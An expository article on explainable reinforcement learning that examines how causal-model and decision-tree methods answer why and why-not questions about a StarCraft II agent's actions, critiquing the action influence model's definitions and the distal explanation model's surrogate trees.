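# Causal-model and text-based explanations of game-playing agents: answering why and why-not questions about actions

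## What is being asked when someone asks an agent "why?" or "why not?"

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of AI research that aims to give people reasons for what a trained agent does. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Much of the work uses games, where the rules are fixed and the score is clear. Some systems answer "why did the agent do that?" and "why did it not do this instead?" in text by following the arrows in a diagram of the game's causes and effects, while others do not use a diagram. People can mean several different things by these questions, and an answer that suits one meaning may be useless or even false under another.

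### Agents and policies

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and reward. As *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) describes, the agent starts with random actions, each action leads to a state of the environment, and the task's designer has assigned that state a reward based on how desirable it is. Over many rounds, the agent learns a policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

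The usual formal frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected return, which is the average value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29 today. An agent can therefore learn to spend on something that earns nothing at once.

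The standard example is StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise armies and attack each other. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses a simplified one-against-one match with four actions and nine state variables. In one state, the agent has one supply depot (a building that raises the limit on army size) and two barracks (where soldiers train), and it builds another supply depot. Most of the benefit comes later, when enemy units and buildings are destroyed.

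An agent's policy is typically a neural network, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. Feeding in the state gives the action, but not the reason for it. Some methods also estimate the return for each action, such as a hypothetical 7.2 for the depot and 6.9 for the barracks. These numbers rank the two actions but contain no information about soldiers or enemies. There is also no model of the game to consult, because in "model-free" learning the agent never learns how the environment works.

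Madumal and colleagues argue that a policy alone cannot answer "why not?" questions, because these concern events that never happened. The gap is narrower than this suggests, since one can give the network an altered state, with three depots instead of one, and see which action it outputs. But the network cannot show what state the game would have reached if the agent had built barracks.

### Why this rather than that

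Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever is offered to explain it the *explanans*. For an agent, the explanandum is an action, and the hard part is choosing the explanans, because any action has far more causes than people want to hear. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that most researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had spent decades studying how people explain things to each other. He surveyed more than 250 papers, and the finding he later called perhaps the most important is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), even when they don't state Q.

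The right answer to a "why?" question depends on the foil, the alternative that the questioner has in mind. The bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, supposedly replied that that was where the money was, which explains why he robbed banks rather than shops but not why he robbed anything. Similarly, "Why did the agent build a supply depot?" could mean why it did that rather than build barracks, attack, or wait. If the questioner names no foil, the explainer has to supply one. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, follow the psychologist Denis Hilton in holding that every why-question has an implicit "rather than". On this view, "why?" is a "why not?" question with the foil left out. They use the simplest foil, that the event did not happen. For example, if a car had not taken road A, the trip would have taken longer,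 so the car took road A to save time.

A good contrastive answer is also short. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition. Under this condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must name something that helped to cause P and that had no counterpart among the events leading up to Q's failure to happen. Miller illustrates this with a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features.

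| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program would have to list all five features to explain why it labelled a picture "bee", but only the stinger and the wings to explain why the label was "bee" rather than "fly".

Lipton argued that "why P and not Q?" takes more to answer than "why P rather than Q?", in reply to the objection that the two questions mean the same thing. Someone who knows only that the creature in the picture has four wings can explain why it is a bee rather than a fly, but cannot give the full causes of the label "bee" or all the reasons why "fly" failed.

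David Lewis had proposed a weaker condition than Lipton's, that one should explain why P happened rather than Q by citing an event in the history of P that would have had no place in the history of Q. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still satisfy his rule, but it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton's condition would exclude it because Oxford had made a matching invitation. The same problem often arises in games. If building a depot and building barracks both lead to destroyed enemy units, the destroyed units do not explain why the agent preferred one building to the other.

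Miller also separates "why P rather than Q?", where the foil Q is hypothetical, from "why P this time but Q last time?", where both events happened, but in different situations. A person watching an agent may well want to ask the second kind of question. Madumal and colleagues define answers only for "why A?" and "why not A?", where A is an action.

They justify this restriction by claiming that people most want these two questions answered, and cite a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami. That experiment doesn't fully support the claim, because it compared how different kinds of explanation affected people's understanding of a system and did not measure which questions they wanted answered. Another 2009 study, by Lim and Dey, did assess demand, and Miller takes it to show that "why not?" questions are important in context-aware applications, which are programs that react to a user's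 circumstances. He also mentions users of a virtual aviation pilot, who looked for information about contrast cases, and the early medical expert system MYCIN, which accepted questions of the form "why didn't you do X?". The choice of questions therefore has decent support, though none of it comes from people watching a game-playing agent.

### Structural causal models

To find the difference between what happened and what did not, a program needs a representation of what causes what. The relevant one here is the structural causal model, as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined it in their two-part 2005 paper *Causes and Explanations*. It has external variables, whose values come from outside the model, and internal variables, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables.

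A delivery robot makes a small example. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a robot moves among five places, including a coffee room, a hallway and the user's office, and its "deliver coffee" action works only if the robot is in the office and has coffee. Take three internal variables: whether the robot has coffee, where it is, and whether the user has coffee after the attempt. The equation for the last one is

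user has coffee = (robot has coffee) AND (robot is in the office).

External variables determine the other two. Suppose the robot is holding coffee in the hallway, tries to deliver it, and the user gets nothing. To test whether the location caused the failure, we change it to "office", leave everything else the same and recompute the outcome. The user now has coffee, so "robot is in the hallway" is an *actual cause* of the failure. In the later form of the definition, which Miller uses, an actual cause has to meet three conditions: the cause and the event both occurred; some change to the cause, with chosen other variables held at their actual values, would have prevented the event; and the cause contains no unnecessary part. If the robot had been in the hallway with no coffee, changing either variable alone would not have helped, so the cause would be the two facts together and neither one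 by itself.

Miller's contrastive version replaces the single cause with a pair of settings of the same variables. One setting is part of a cause of the fact, and the other would be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The two settings must have no values in common, and the pair must include every variable that qualifies. For "why does the user have no coffee, rather than coffee?" the pair is (hallway, office). It leaves out the robot having coffee, which is true in both cases. If the foil is impossible under the model, no such pair exists, and Miller thinks the right answer is then that the foil was impossible. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (a 2023 reply to Miller) proposes changes to these conditions, so their exact wording remains open, but the game-playing systems mostly need only the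 condition that the two settings differ.

What counts as an explanation also depends on the listener. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl treat an explanation as a cause that the questioner did not already know. Someone who can see the robot in the hallway learns nothing from being told where it is, but may not know the rule that delivery works only in the office. For such cases, Halpern and Pearl give a more general definition, in which the answer can include part of the model. Miller extends this definition to contrastive questions. Madumal and colleagues assume they have no information about what the listener knows. Their action influence model is a structural causal model with an action attached to each edge.

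### Three readings of "why?"

The coffee equation describes an office. It would be just as true of a robot that wandered about at random. This matters because "why did the agent do that?" can be a request for any of three things:

- how the game works, for instance that supply depots allow a larger army and a larger army destroys more of the enemy;
- why the action was a good idea, for instance that one more depot raised the expected return by more than barracks would have;
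- why this policy chose the action, meaning which features of the state actually produced that output.

The answers often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. They would differ for an agent that had picked up a crude habit in training of building a depot whenever the game is less than two minutes old. In the state with one depot, everything just said about armies and expected return may be correct, but the agent built the depot because of the game clock. If it had three depots in the first minute, it would build a fourth, which would surprise anyone who had taken the explanation about army size as an account of its policy.

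Published work sometimes mixes these readings. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one of its studies as a way to understand why an agent takes specific actions, but the study learns a structural causal model of the environment's dynamics. For CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, that model predicts the dynamics almost perfectly (R² = 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is very good evidence that the model captures how the cart and pole move, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose its actions, because the same equations would hold under a policy that dropped the pole every time.

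The formalism does not require this. Miller also applies it to a planning program, where the equations describe how the program selects actions. It chooses an action if the action serves a current goal and the action's precondition holds. The answer to "Why action 1 rather than action 2?" can then be that the goal action 2 serves is not a current goal, which is a statement about the program making the choice. Miller can write these equations because such a planner's selection rule is explicit. For a trained network, somebody has to infer the rule from behaviour. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns causal graphs from an agent's recorded play. It presents them as surrogates that should match the policy's behaviour over that play, and explicitly makes no claim to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

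Action influence models fall between these cases. Madumal and colleagues say they want to explain the agent's behaviour using knowledge of how actions influence the environment. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) classes their work with methods that operate "at the environment or policy level", which doesn't settle whether the models explain the game or the agent. Using knowledge of the game to explain the agent seems reasonable if the agent plays well and pursues the goals in the graph, but it is a guess if the agent has odd habits.

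### How researchers measure an explanation

Experiments with people most often use *task prediction*, in which participants watch an agent, receive explanations, and then predict what the agent will do in a new situation. The test fits Puiutta and Veith's definition of interpretability, which includes enabling non-expert users to predict a model's behaviour. But it follows from the three readings that a high score need not mean the explanation revealed anything about the policy, because a person who has merely learned how the game works can predict a competent player fairly well, however that player chooses its actions.

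*Satisfaction* and *trust scales* are questionnaires on which participants rate the explanation or their confidence in the agent. Because these ratings record opinion, a fluent but wrong answer could score well on either scale. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduces the successor to the action influence model, notes that participants in an earlier experiment on human-robot teams reported their own trust, so it was unclear whether the gain in trust came from understanding the system.

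*Action-prediction accuracy* is the share of cases in which the explanation model, given the current state, correctly predicts the agent's next action. Measuring it requires no participants. Madumal and colleagues call both this measure and the test on people "task prediction", which makes the two easy to confuse. They measure the model's accuracy because a model too inaccurate to predict the agent's next action will be of no use to a person either. The figure means little without a baseline. If an agent attacks in 80 per cent of states, a model that always predicts "attack" is right 80 per cent of the time.

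*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what drives the policy, and it is the hardest of these to establish. Prediction accuracy is evidence for it, but two different rules can make the same predictions for every recorded state. If the agent with the two-minute habit always has few depots early in the game and many later on, "build when depots are few" will predict its play as well as "build when the game is young". Telling the rules apart requires testing the agent in a state where their predictions differ, such as an early game with plenty of depots.

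## How does a hand-built causal graph produce an answer?

The action influence model produces an answer in three steps. First, a person draws a graph of the game's causes and effects. Then, while the agent trains, a program fits an equation to each effect in the graph. Finally, when someone asks about an action, the program follows the graph from that action to the variables that bring reward, and a template turns the path into a sentence. The program needs only a record of the states the agent met and the actions it took, not access to the agent's neural network, so the same method can be used for agents that learned in different ways. Madumal and colleagues presented the model at the AAAI conference in 2020, and their 2019 preprint has much the same design but a different worked example.

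### The StarCraft II graph

In the reduced match, the agent can do four things: build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit, or attack. It plays against the game's built-in opponent and earns reward for the enemy units and buildings it destroys. Nine variables describe its situation:

- the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks;
- the number, health and location of its own units;
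- the enemy's location;
- the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed.

Each variable is a node, and each arrow between nodes is labeled with the action that makes one variable influence the other. The arrow from workers to supply depots is labeled "build supply depot", since workers add nothing to the number of depots until the agent gives that order. Two arrows labeled "train offensive unit", one from depots and one from barracks, lead to army size, which is the number of the agent's own units. Arrows labeled "attack" lead from army size to destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

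Eight of the twelve action labels in the drawing are "attack". Four variables (army size, unit health, unit location and enemy location) and two kinds of destruction make eight pairs, so each of the four presumably influences both kinds.

A chain through this graph usually passes through several actions. For example, one chain runs from depots to army size to destroyed enemies, so building a depot leads to destroyed enemies only if the agent later trains soldiers and attacks with them. The labels on the arrows show these later actions, but the answers that Madumal and colleagues generate never include them. Their successor model adds one of the later actions to the answer.

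### One equation for each variable and action

Where an ordinary structural causal model has one equation per internal variable, this one can have several, one for each action that influences the variable, because the same quantity may change in different ways depending on what the agent does. The formal definition has five ingredients:

- U, the external variables;
- V, the internal variables, which in StarCraft II are the nine above;
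- R, the range of values that each variable can take;
- A, the set of actions;
- F, the set of equations, in which F(X, A) gives the effect on variable X of doing action A.

For army size and the action "train offensive unit", the equation has the form

army size = F(supply depots, barracks).

The equation for army size applies only when the agent trains units. If the agent attacks instead, depots have no influence on army size at that step. If the eight attack arrows run as suggested, the whole graph needs only five equations, one each for depots, barracks, army size, destroyed units and destroyed buildings. The other four variables have no incoming arrows, so their values come from the game.

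Reward variables are the graph's sinks, the nodes with no outgoing arrows. In StarCraft II these are destroyed units and destroyed buildings. Giving every node its value in the current state produces what Madumal and colleagues call the *actual instantiation*. The external variables then no longer matter, because the game state has already fixed everything they could have determined.

### Fitting the equations to recorded play

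The graph determines which variables enter each equation. The numbers in each equation come from regression, which means choosing, from a family of formulas, the one whose predictions are closest to the data.

The data come from the agent's own training. At each step the program records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws small batches of these records at random and uses each record to update only the equations for the action it contains. For example, a record in which the agent built a supply depot updates the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. This reuse of stored steps is called experience replay, and many reinforcement learning algorithms already use it.

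For StarCraft II, the preprint used linear regression, in which the army equation looks like this:

army size = a + b × depots + c × barracks.

The program picks a, b and c. Madumal and colleagues concede in the preprint that linearity is a strong assumption for such a game. For example, an agent with one barracks and ten depots gains nothing soon from raising its army limit with another depot, but the linear formula still adds b soldiers for every depot. Other regression methods avoid this problem, and the published version allows any of them, including small neural networks.

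The depot equation has a stranger property. Its inputs can only be *other* variables, so the number of depots the agent already has cannot enter it. Suppose that the records of depot-building show 2 depots afterwards when there were 8 workers, 3 when there were 12, and 4 when there were 16. (These figures are invented.) The fitted equation is then

depots = workers ÷ 4.

In a state with 12 workers and 1 depot, building one depot would give 2, but the equation gives 3. The equation estimates the usual number of depots at that stage of the game, based on the times when the agent was building them, so it is a poor forecast of the next state.

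Madumal and colleagues call such a value "optimal" or "maximum", but "usual" would be safer. The records come from training, which starts with more or less random play, and regression averages over whatever is in the batch. By the end of training the average may be close to what a strong player would do, but the fitting procedure doesn't check this.

A good fit also does not prove that one variable causes another. Workers and depots both become more numerous as a match goes on, so a regression of one on the other would probably fit well even if workers had no effect on depots. Madumal and colleagues argue that a person can specify the direction of the arrows much more easily than a full model of the game, and that data can then test the choice. The first claim seems plausible for a graph of nine variables. The test is weak if it only checks how well the regressions fit, because a reversed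 arrow might fit just as well.

Learning a complete model of the environment is hard, so the equations only need to approximate it well enough to answer questions about hypothetical actions. But somebody must still supply the graph, and Madumal (2020) acknowledges in *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a summary of his doctoral work, that this is not always possible.

### Answering "why?"

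With the graph filled in, the program can answer "why did the agent build a supply depot?" It finds the arrow that carries this action and goes to the node at its head, the number of depots. From there it follows every path forward until it reaches the sinks. The result is a *complete explanation*, which consists of

- the head variable, here depots;
- the intermediate variables, here army size;
- the reward variables, here destroyed units and destroyed buildings,

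each with its current value.

In a larger graph the list of intermediate variables could be very long. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a *minimally complete explanation*, which keeps the head variable, the reward variables and the variables immediately before the reward, and drops whatever lies between. Imagine a bigger game with an action "train worker" and the chain

workers → minerals → depots → army size → destroyed units.

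The minimally complete explanation would cite workers, army size and destroyed units, and leave out minerals and depots. Madumal and colleagues describe the rule in words as taking the first and last arrows of the chain with the nodes at their ends, which isn't quite the same. If the first arrow runs from workers to minerals, minerals would stay in. The difference doesn't show up in StarCraft II, where the chain for a depot is so short that the minimal and complete explanations are identical.

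Madumal and colleagues keep the two ends for a reason drawn from psychology, citing a 1997 paper by John McClure and Denis Hilton for the claim that the goal matters most when people explain actions. An agent's goal is reward, but a reward is only a number, so they use the variables that trigger it instead. The head variable gives the immediate reason for the action.

McClure and Hilton's subtitle, however, is "When preconditions are better explanations than goals", and the definition omits preconditions. It includes only the variable at the head of the action's arrow and what follows from it, so the explanation leaves out anything at the tail, such as the workers needed to build a depot.

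This hardly matters for depots, but it makes the answer to "why attack?" circular. The attack arrows end at destroyed units and destroyed buildings, which are also the goals. If the definition is followed literally, the agent attacks to destroy more of the enemy because its goal is to destroy more of the enemy. Someone watching the match would more likely want to know why it attacked *now*. The most plausible reasons are a large army, healthy units and a known enemy position, which are all at the tails of the arrows.

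An action with several arrows can produce several candidate explanations. To choose among them, the program described in the preprint adds up the gaps between the current and "optimal" values of each candidate's variables. It presents the candidate with the largest total, on the theory that the most surprising fact will best resolve the listener's puzzlement. As written, the rule adds raw numbers, so a gap of 40 points of unit health would outweigh a gap of two depots, regardless of their importance. The published account of how to generate explanations omits the rule.

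### "Why not build barracks?"

To answer a "why not?" question, the program needs a second set of values that describes what would happen under the foil, so it can compare them with the first. Madumal and colleagues call this second set the *counterfactual instantiation*. Variables upstream of the foil action keep their current values, and the program computes new values for those downstream by running the equations forward along the foil's chain.

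The program then has a minimally complete explanation for the fact, with values from the actual state, and another for the foil, with values from the counterfactual state. A *minimally complete contrastive explanation* consists of the fact's values that differ from the foil's, the corresponding foil values, and the reward variables of the action the agent took. Madumal and colleagues intend this to satisfy Lipton's difference condition, as Miller formulated it.

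Their published example is a state in which the agent builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The chain for the fact runs from depots through army size to the two kinds of destruction. The chain for the foil starts at barracks and then follows the same route. These are the values they give:

| Variable | Actual | Counterfactual | On the chain for "build barracks"? |
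|---|---|---|---|
| Workers (W) | 12 | 12 | no |
| Supply depots (S) | 1 | 3 | no |
| Barracks (B) | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Army size (A_n) | 22 | 22 | yes |
| Destroyed enemy units (D_u) | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Destroyed enemy buildings (D_b) | 7 | 7 | yes |

Only the number of depots differs between the two columns. The contrastive explanation is therefore

(S = 1), (S = 3), (D_u = 10, D_b = 7),

and the program contrasts one depot with three. A template then writes the sentence. It opens with "Because it is more desirable to do action build supply depot", gives the immediate purpose as having more supply depots, and closes with the goal, more destroyed units and more destroyed buildings.

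### Where do the three depots come from?

They don't come from the definition of the counterfactual instantiation, which lets only variables downstream of "build barracks" change. Depots are not downstream, wherever the arrow for barracks begins. Even if it began at depots, depots would be upstream and would keep their current value of 1.

The rest of the column is also puzzling, because the four variables that the definition allows to change all keep their old values. That could happen if the equations for barracks, army size, destroyed units and destroyed buildings each returned the current value, but four such coincidences are unlikely. If the three depots were real, army size should have changed, since depots are one of the two inputs to its equation. An army of 22 with either one depot or three would mean that extra depots add no soldiers, which contradicts the point of the explanation.

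The 3 more likely comes from the depot equation, which belongs to the action the agent took. With 12 workers, that equation may return 3. Madumal and colleagues support this reading by saying that the explanation needs the "optimal/maximum" value of S at the given moment. They also use the equations this way to predict the agent's next action, by comparing each equation's output with the current value and picking the action with the largest gap. On this reading, the agent has one depot when it would usually have three, and building another helps close the gap.

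That is a sensible reason for building a depot, but it compares the present with a target and doesn't involve barracks. The same gap would exist if the question had been "why not attack?"

The definition would have its own trouble if the program followed it exactly. Take an invented army equation that fits the published state:

army size = 2 + 8 × depots + 6 × barracks.

With one depot and two barracks, the equation correctly gives an army of 22. If the foil raises the number of barracks to three, the equation gives 28. The definition compares this 28 with the actual value of 22, so the contrast favours the barracks that the agent did not build. This happens because the definition runs the equations forward only for the foil, and for the fact it uses the values from before the action has had any effect. Simulating the agent's actual action, building a second depot, would give an army of 30,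 which is a reason to prefer the depot to a third barracks.

Madumal and colleagues also describe the counterfactual instantiation as giving the "optimal" conditions under which the agent would select the foil. However, running equations forward from an action gives its consequences, not the conditions for choosing it. For example, "With a third barracks the army would grow to 28" states a consequence. Many people asking "why not?" want something closer to a condition, such as "The agent would build barracks if it had only one". *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* moves towards such conditions by answering a version of the barracks question from a decision tree, with the number of barracks as the contrasted variable.

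### The intersection sign

Madumal and colleagues explain the contrastive definition in words as "we only explain things that are different between the actual and counterfactual". The formula next to those words says something else. It asks for the largest set of variables such that

(values for the fact) ∩ (values for the foil) ≠ ∅.

The sign ∩ stands for what two sets have in common, and ∅ for the empty set, so the condition is that the two sides share at least one value.

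In the barracks example, the fact's side has one depot, an army of 22, ten destroyed units and seven destroyed buildings. The foil's side has two barracks and the same last three values. Because the two sides overlap, the condition holds for all of the fact's variables at once, so the largest set is the whole explanation, with nothing filtered out. The published answer fails the condition because "one depot" and "three depots" have no value in common.

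Changing ≠ to = fixes most of this. The program would then look for the largest set of variables on which the two sides always differ, as the written description and Miller's definition require. The ≠ is very probably a notation error, though it appears in both the preprint and the published version. A programmer who implemented the formula as printed would get explanations full of variables that do not differ.

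The sign may have been meant to apply to the variables' names rather than their values. The program would first find the variables that occur in both chains and then compare their values. The successor paper uses an intersection in roughly this way. But the chains for depots and barracks share only army size and the two kinds of destruction, so the answer would leave out depots. No reading of the formula produces the published contrast of one depot with three from the published chains. In their survey, Puiutta and Veith reproduce the barracks chain and the sentence about depots next to each other without commenting on the mismatch.

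### What reaches the reader

The template sentence contains no numbers. It omits the twelve workers, two barracks and army of 22, and reduces the contrast between one depot and three, the only difference the program found, to the word "more". A reader cannot tell how short of depots the agent is or at what point it would stop building them.

The answer also doesn't mention the barracks, although the question was why the agent did not build them. It would answer "why build a supply depot?" equally well. The goal at the end of the sentence doesn't explain why the agent chose the depot over the barracks, because the causal chain for barracks leads to the same destroyed units and buildings, and Lipton's condition excludes a reason that both options share.

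The sentence also leaves out army size, because it has the same value in both columns. But army size links depots to destroyed enemies, and without it a newcomer to StarCraft II can't guess why a storage building would help win a battle. In the experiment with human participants, Madumal and colleagues displayed the relevant part of the graph beside the text, which would have supplied the link to anyone who read the graph.

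The phrase "more desirable" needs some caution because the ranking it implies comes from the template. The program has a record that the agent built a depot, but the model has no estimate of expected return for either action, and the procedure never compares the destruction that would follow from each.

The preprint's version of the example was better in one respect, because its answer included a number and a reason that concerned the barracks. In this version the agent trained a marine (a basic soldier), and the question was again why it had not built barracks. The answer first said that the number of barracks is 2, "which is optimal", and then mentioned the marine, the larger army and the destroyed enemies.

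Together, the two versions contain most of a good answer. If a player with 12 workers usually has 3 depots and 2 barracks, the program could have written: "The agent has one supply depot, and at this stage it usually has three. It already has its usual two barracks." That would be about as short as the published sentence, and a reader could check it against the screen.

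## Do the answers say why the agent chose the action, or only why it was a good idea?

The answers mostly explain why the action was a good idea. The inventors of the action influence model came to agree, writing in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the structural equations model the environment rather than the agent's policy, so the answers don't cover why the agent chose the action. For example, the depot equation relates depots to workers and doesn't include the agent's neural network.

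The criticism is slightly too harsh, because the agent's habits do affect the equations. An agent that always stopped at two depots would produce a different depot equation from one that went on to six, even though both played the same game. The equations reflect both the game and how this agent tended to play it during training, without separating the two.

### Predicting the next action from the gaps

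Madumal and colleagues tested their equations against the agent's behaviour by using them to predict its next action. The program based each prediction on the equation whose output differed most from the current value of its variable.

This rule assumes that the agent tries to follow the optimal policy and takes the action that best corrects any departure from it. A trained network doesn't compute these departures, though a good player might well act this way. The rule also compares raw numbers regardless of their importance and ignores whether they are above or below their usual values, which no sensible player would do. If an agent has five depots when three are usual, the rule treats the surplus as a reason to build a sixth.

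Even so, the rule often predicts the agent's action correctly. Madumal and colleagues tested it on the StarCraft II agent and on agents trained for five standard tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), rocking an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), ferrying passengers around a grid (Taxi), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and walking on two legs (BipedalWalker). Accuracy was lowest in BipedalWalker, at 56 to 57 per cent depending on the type of regression, and highest in StarCraft II, at 91 to 95 per cent. They attributed the low accuracy to BipedalWalker's continuous actions, which their model cannot handle accurately, and the high accuracy to StarCraft II's clear causal structure.

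The result may be good simply because "attack" is so often the right answer. The published figures include no baseline, so nobody can tell how much of the 91 to 95 per cent a program would get by always guessing "attack".

A high score shows that large gaps were correlated with the agent's choices in the states it reached, but not that the gaps caused those choices. An agent that chose its actions by the game clock could produce the same score. A low score would be clearer evidence against the model, though the problem might be the gap rule rather than the equations.

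### A small tree that imitates the agent

The successor, the distal explanation model, derives its reasons from a surrogate policy instead of the equations. The surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether the army has more than five soldiers, that lead to an action. The program fits the tree to the stored records of the agent's training so that it gives the action the agent took in each state.

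A tree can grow so large that a reader who asks one question might get dozens of conditions back. The distal model therefore allows only as many leaves as there are actions. For StarCraft II, that means four leaves and three conditions. CartPole has two actions, so its tree has two leaves and one condition on one variable.

The table gives action-prediction accuracy in per cent for both models. The older model has three columns because Madumal and colleagues tried three kinds of regression. The last column is for a tree that could grow until every leaf contained only one action.

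| Domain | State variables / actions | Equations: linear | Equations: regression tree | Equations: small neural network | Distal model: limited tree | Distal model: unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
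| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The limited tree beats the best version of the equations in every environment, by 19 percentage points in MountainCar but by less than one in LunarLander. This is unsurprising, because the tree learned to predict actions, whereas the equations learned to predict variables and needed the gap rule to turn these into actions. The CartPole result is the most striking, because one threshold on one variable reproduces nearly 97 per cent of the network's actions.

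In StarCraft II the unlimited tree does worse than the limited one by more than 11 points, and worse than the old equations too. This is probably because the training records include the agent's early, near-random play, which a tree that keeps growing until every leaf is pure will memorise. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this with a method called DAgger, which collects states from the play of both the finished agent and the tree, and trains the tree on what the agent would do in them. DAgger requires access to an agent that can be run, whereas the distal model can be trained from saved records.

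There is a good reason to keep the tree small. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) restricts its own surrogates on the grounds that a more flexible one would measure the surrogate's capacity rather than the content of the explanation. But a tree with one leaf per action can give only one reason for each action. If the agent builds depots both when its army is small and when it is about to reach the limit on army size, such a tree can include only one of these situations. A limit of four leaves also doesn't guarantee that every action gets one. Two leaves might both be "attack", and an action the agent rarely takes might have none, in which case the tree can't answer questions about it.

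Trees meant to capture a complicated policy in full are much bigger. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the tree for each agent has about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. Trees of this size may be suitable for a program that checks them for errors, but they are too big for a person who wants to know why the agent chose an action.

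### Getting an answer out of the tree

To answer "why did the agent build a supply depot?", the program follows the tree from the root to the "build supply depot" leaf and notes the variables on the way. In StarCraft II, these are army size (at most 5) and number of barracks (more than 2). It then keeps only those that also lie on the causal chain for building a depot, and adds the goal.

The worked example of this in *Distal Explanations* is inconsistent. The text names barracks as the variable shared by the tree and the chain, but the example sentence uses army size, saying that the agent builds a depot because it has 4 soldiers and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. Army size is correct, since the chain for depots passes through it and not through barracks. The example also gives the agent one barracks, but the tree requires more than two to build a depot. According to that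 tree, an agent with 4 soldiers and one barracks would build barracks.

Correcting the example would not fix the problem with the filter. With five soldiers or fewer, the tree chooses between a depot and barracks based on the number of barracks. The filter then removes barracks from the answer as causally irrelevant. The number of barracks doesn't affect what a depot does in the game, but according to the surrogate it determines which of the two the agent chooses. The answer therefore combines information about the policy and the game, but omits the condition the tree used to choose the depot over barracks.

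The program does better on "why not?" questions. Suppose the agent has 3 barracks and at most 5 soldiers and builds a depot, and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The program starts with the question nearest the leaf, which is whether there are more than 2 barracks, and changes the number from 3 to 1.99, just 0.01 past the boundary. It runs this altered state through the tree, which now gives "build barracks". The number of barracks is on the causal chain for the foil, so the filter keeps it, and the program contrasts 3 with 1.99.

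The agent can't have 1.99 barracks, but 2 is also on the other side of the boundary, so a person could write, "The agent has three barracks. With two, it would have built another." The action influence model failed to provide this kind of condition. It concerns the foil, and a reader could check it by watching the agent play.

The program tries the altered state on the tree but never on the agent, so it does not check whether the agent would act as the tree predicts. The accuracy table measures only how well the tree predicts the agent's recorded actions. An agent whose network switches to building barracks at one barracks, or never switches, could still match the tree in 97 per cent of recorded states if states with two barracks and a small army were rare.

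### Actions that make other actions possible

The distal model also adds future actions to its explanations. Psychologists use the term *opportunity chain* for a sequence in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, rain from a storm turns to ice overnight, and the next day someone slips on the ice and is hurt. The storm made the slip possible but did not cause the injury by itself. In StarCraft II, building barracks enables the agent to train soldiers. *Distal Explanations* calls the later action, training soldiers, the *distal action*. In psychology, a distal cause is usually in the remote past, whereas the distal action here is in the future.

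The idea of including it came from a study of 30 people recruited online. Ten watched an agent play StarCraft II without explanations, ten received explanations based on states and actions, and ten received causal explanations from the action influence model. Over eight rounds, each participant then watched new play, predicted the agent's next action and explained its behaviour in their own words. The researchers broke the resulting 240 explanations into fragments and tagged them by theme. References to the agent's actions and to features of the game were the most common, and references to time, including future actions, came third. One participant wrote that the AI would want to "have barracks so that it can then train soldiers".

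*Distal Explanations* concludes that participants predominantly referred to a future action that depended on the current one. The data don't fully support this. The "temporal" tag also covers remarks about timing, such as that the agent will train marines "right away". More seriously, participants wrote their explanations on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, so it is unsurprising that they mentioned the future. The study is evidence about how people like to explain an agent, which is a good reason to design answers in that form but has no bearing on how the agent chooses.

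To find the distal action, the program uses a small recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The network has a single hidden layer of 10 units. It takes a sequence of the agent's states and actions and predicts the next action on the causal chain and the reward the agent can expect from it. The program includes the prediction in the answer only if the predicted action also lies on the causal chain of the agent's current action.

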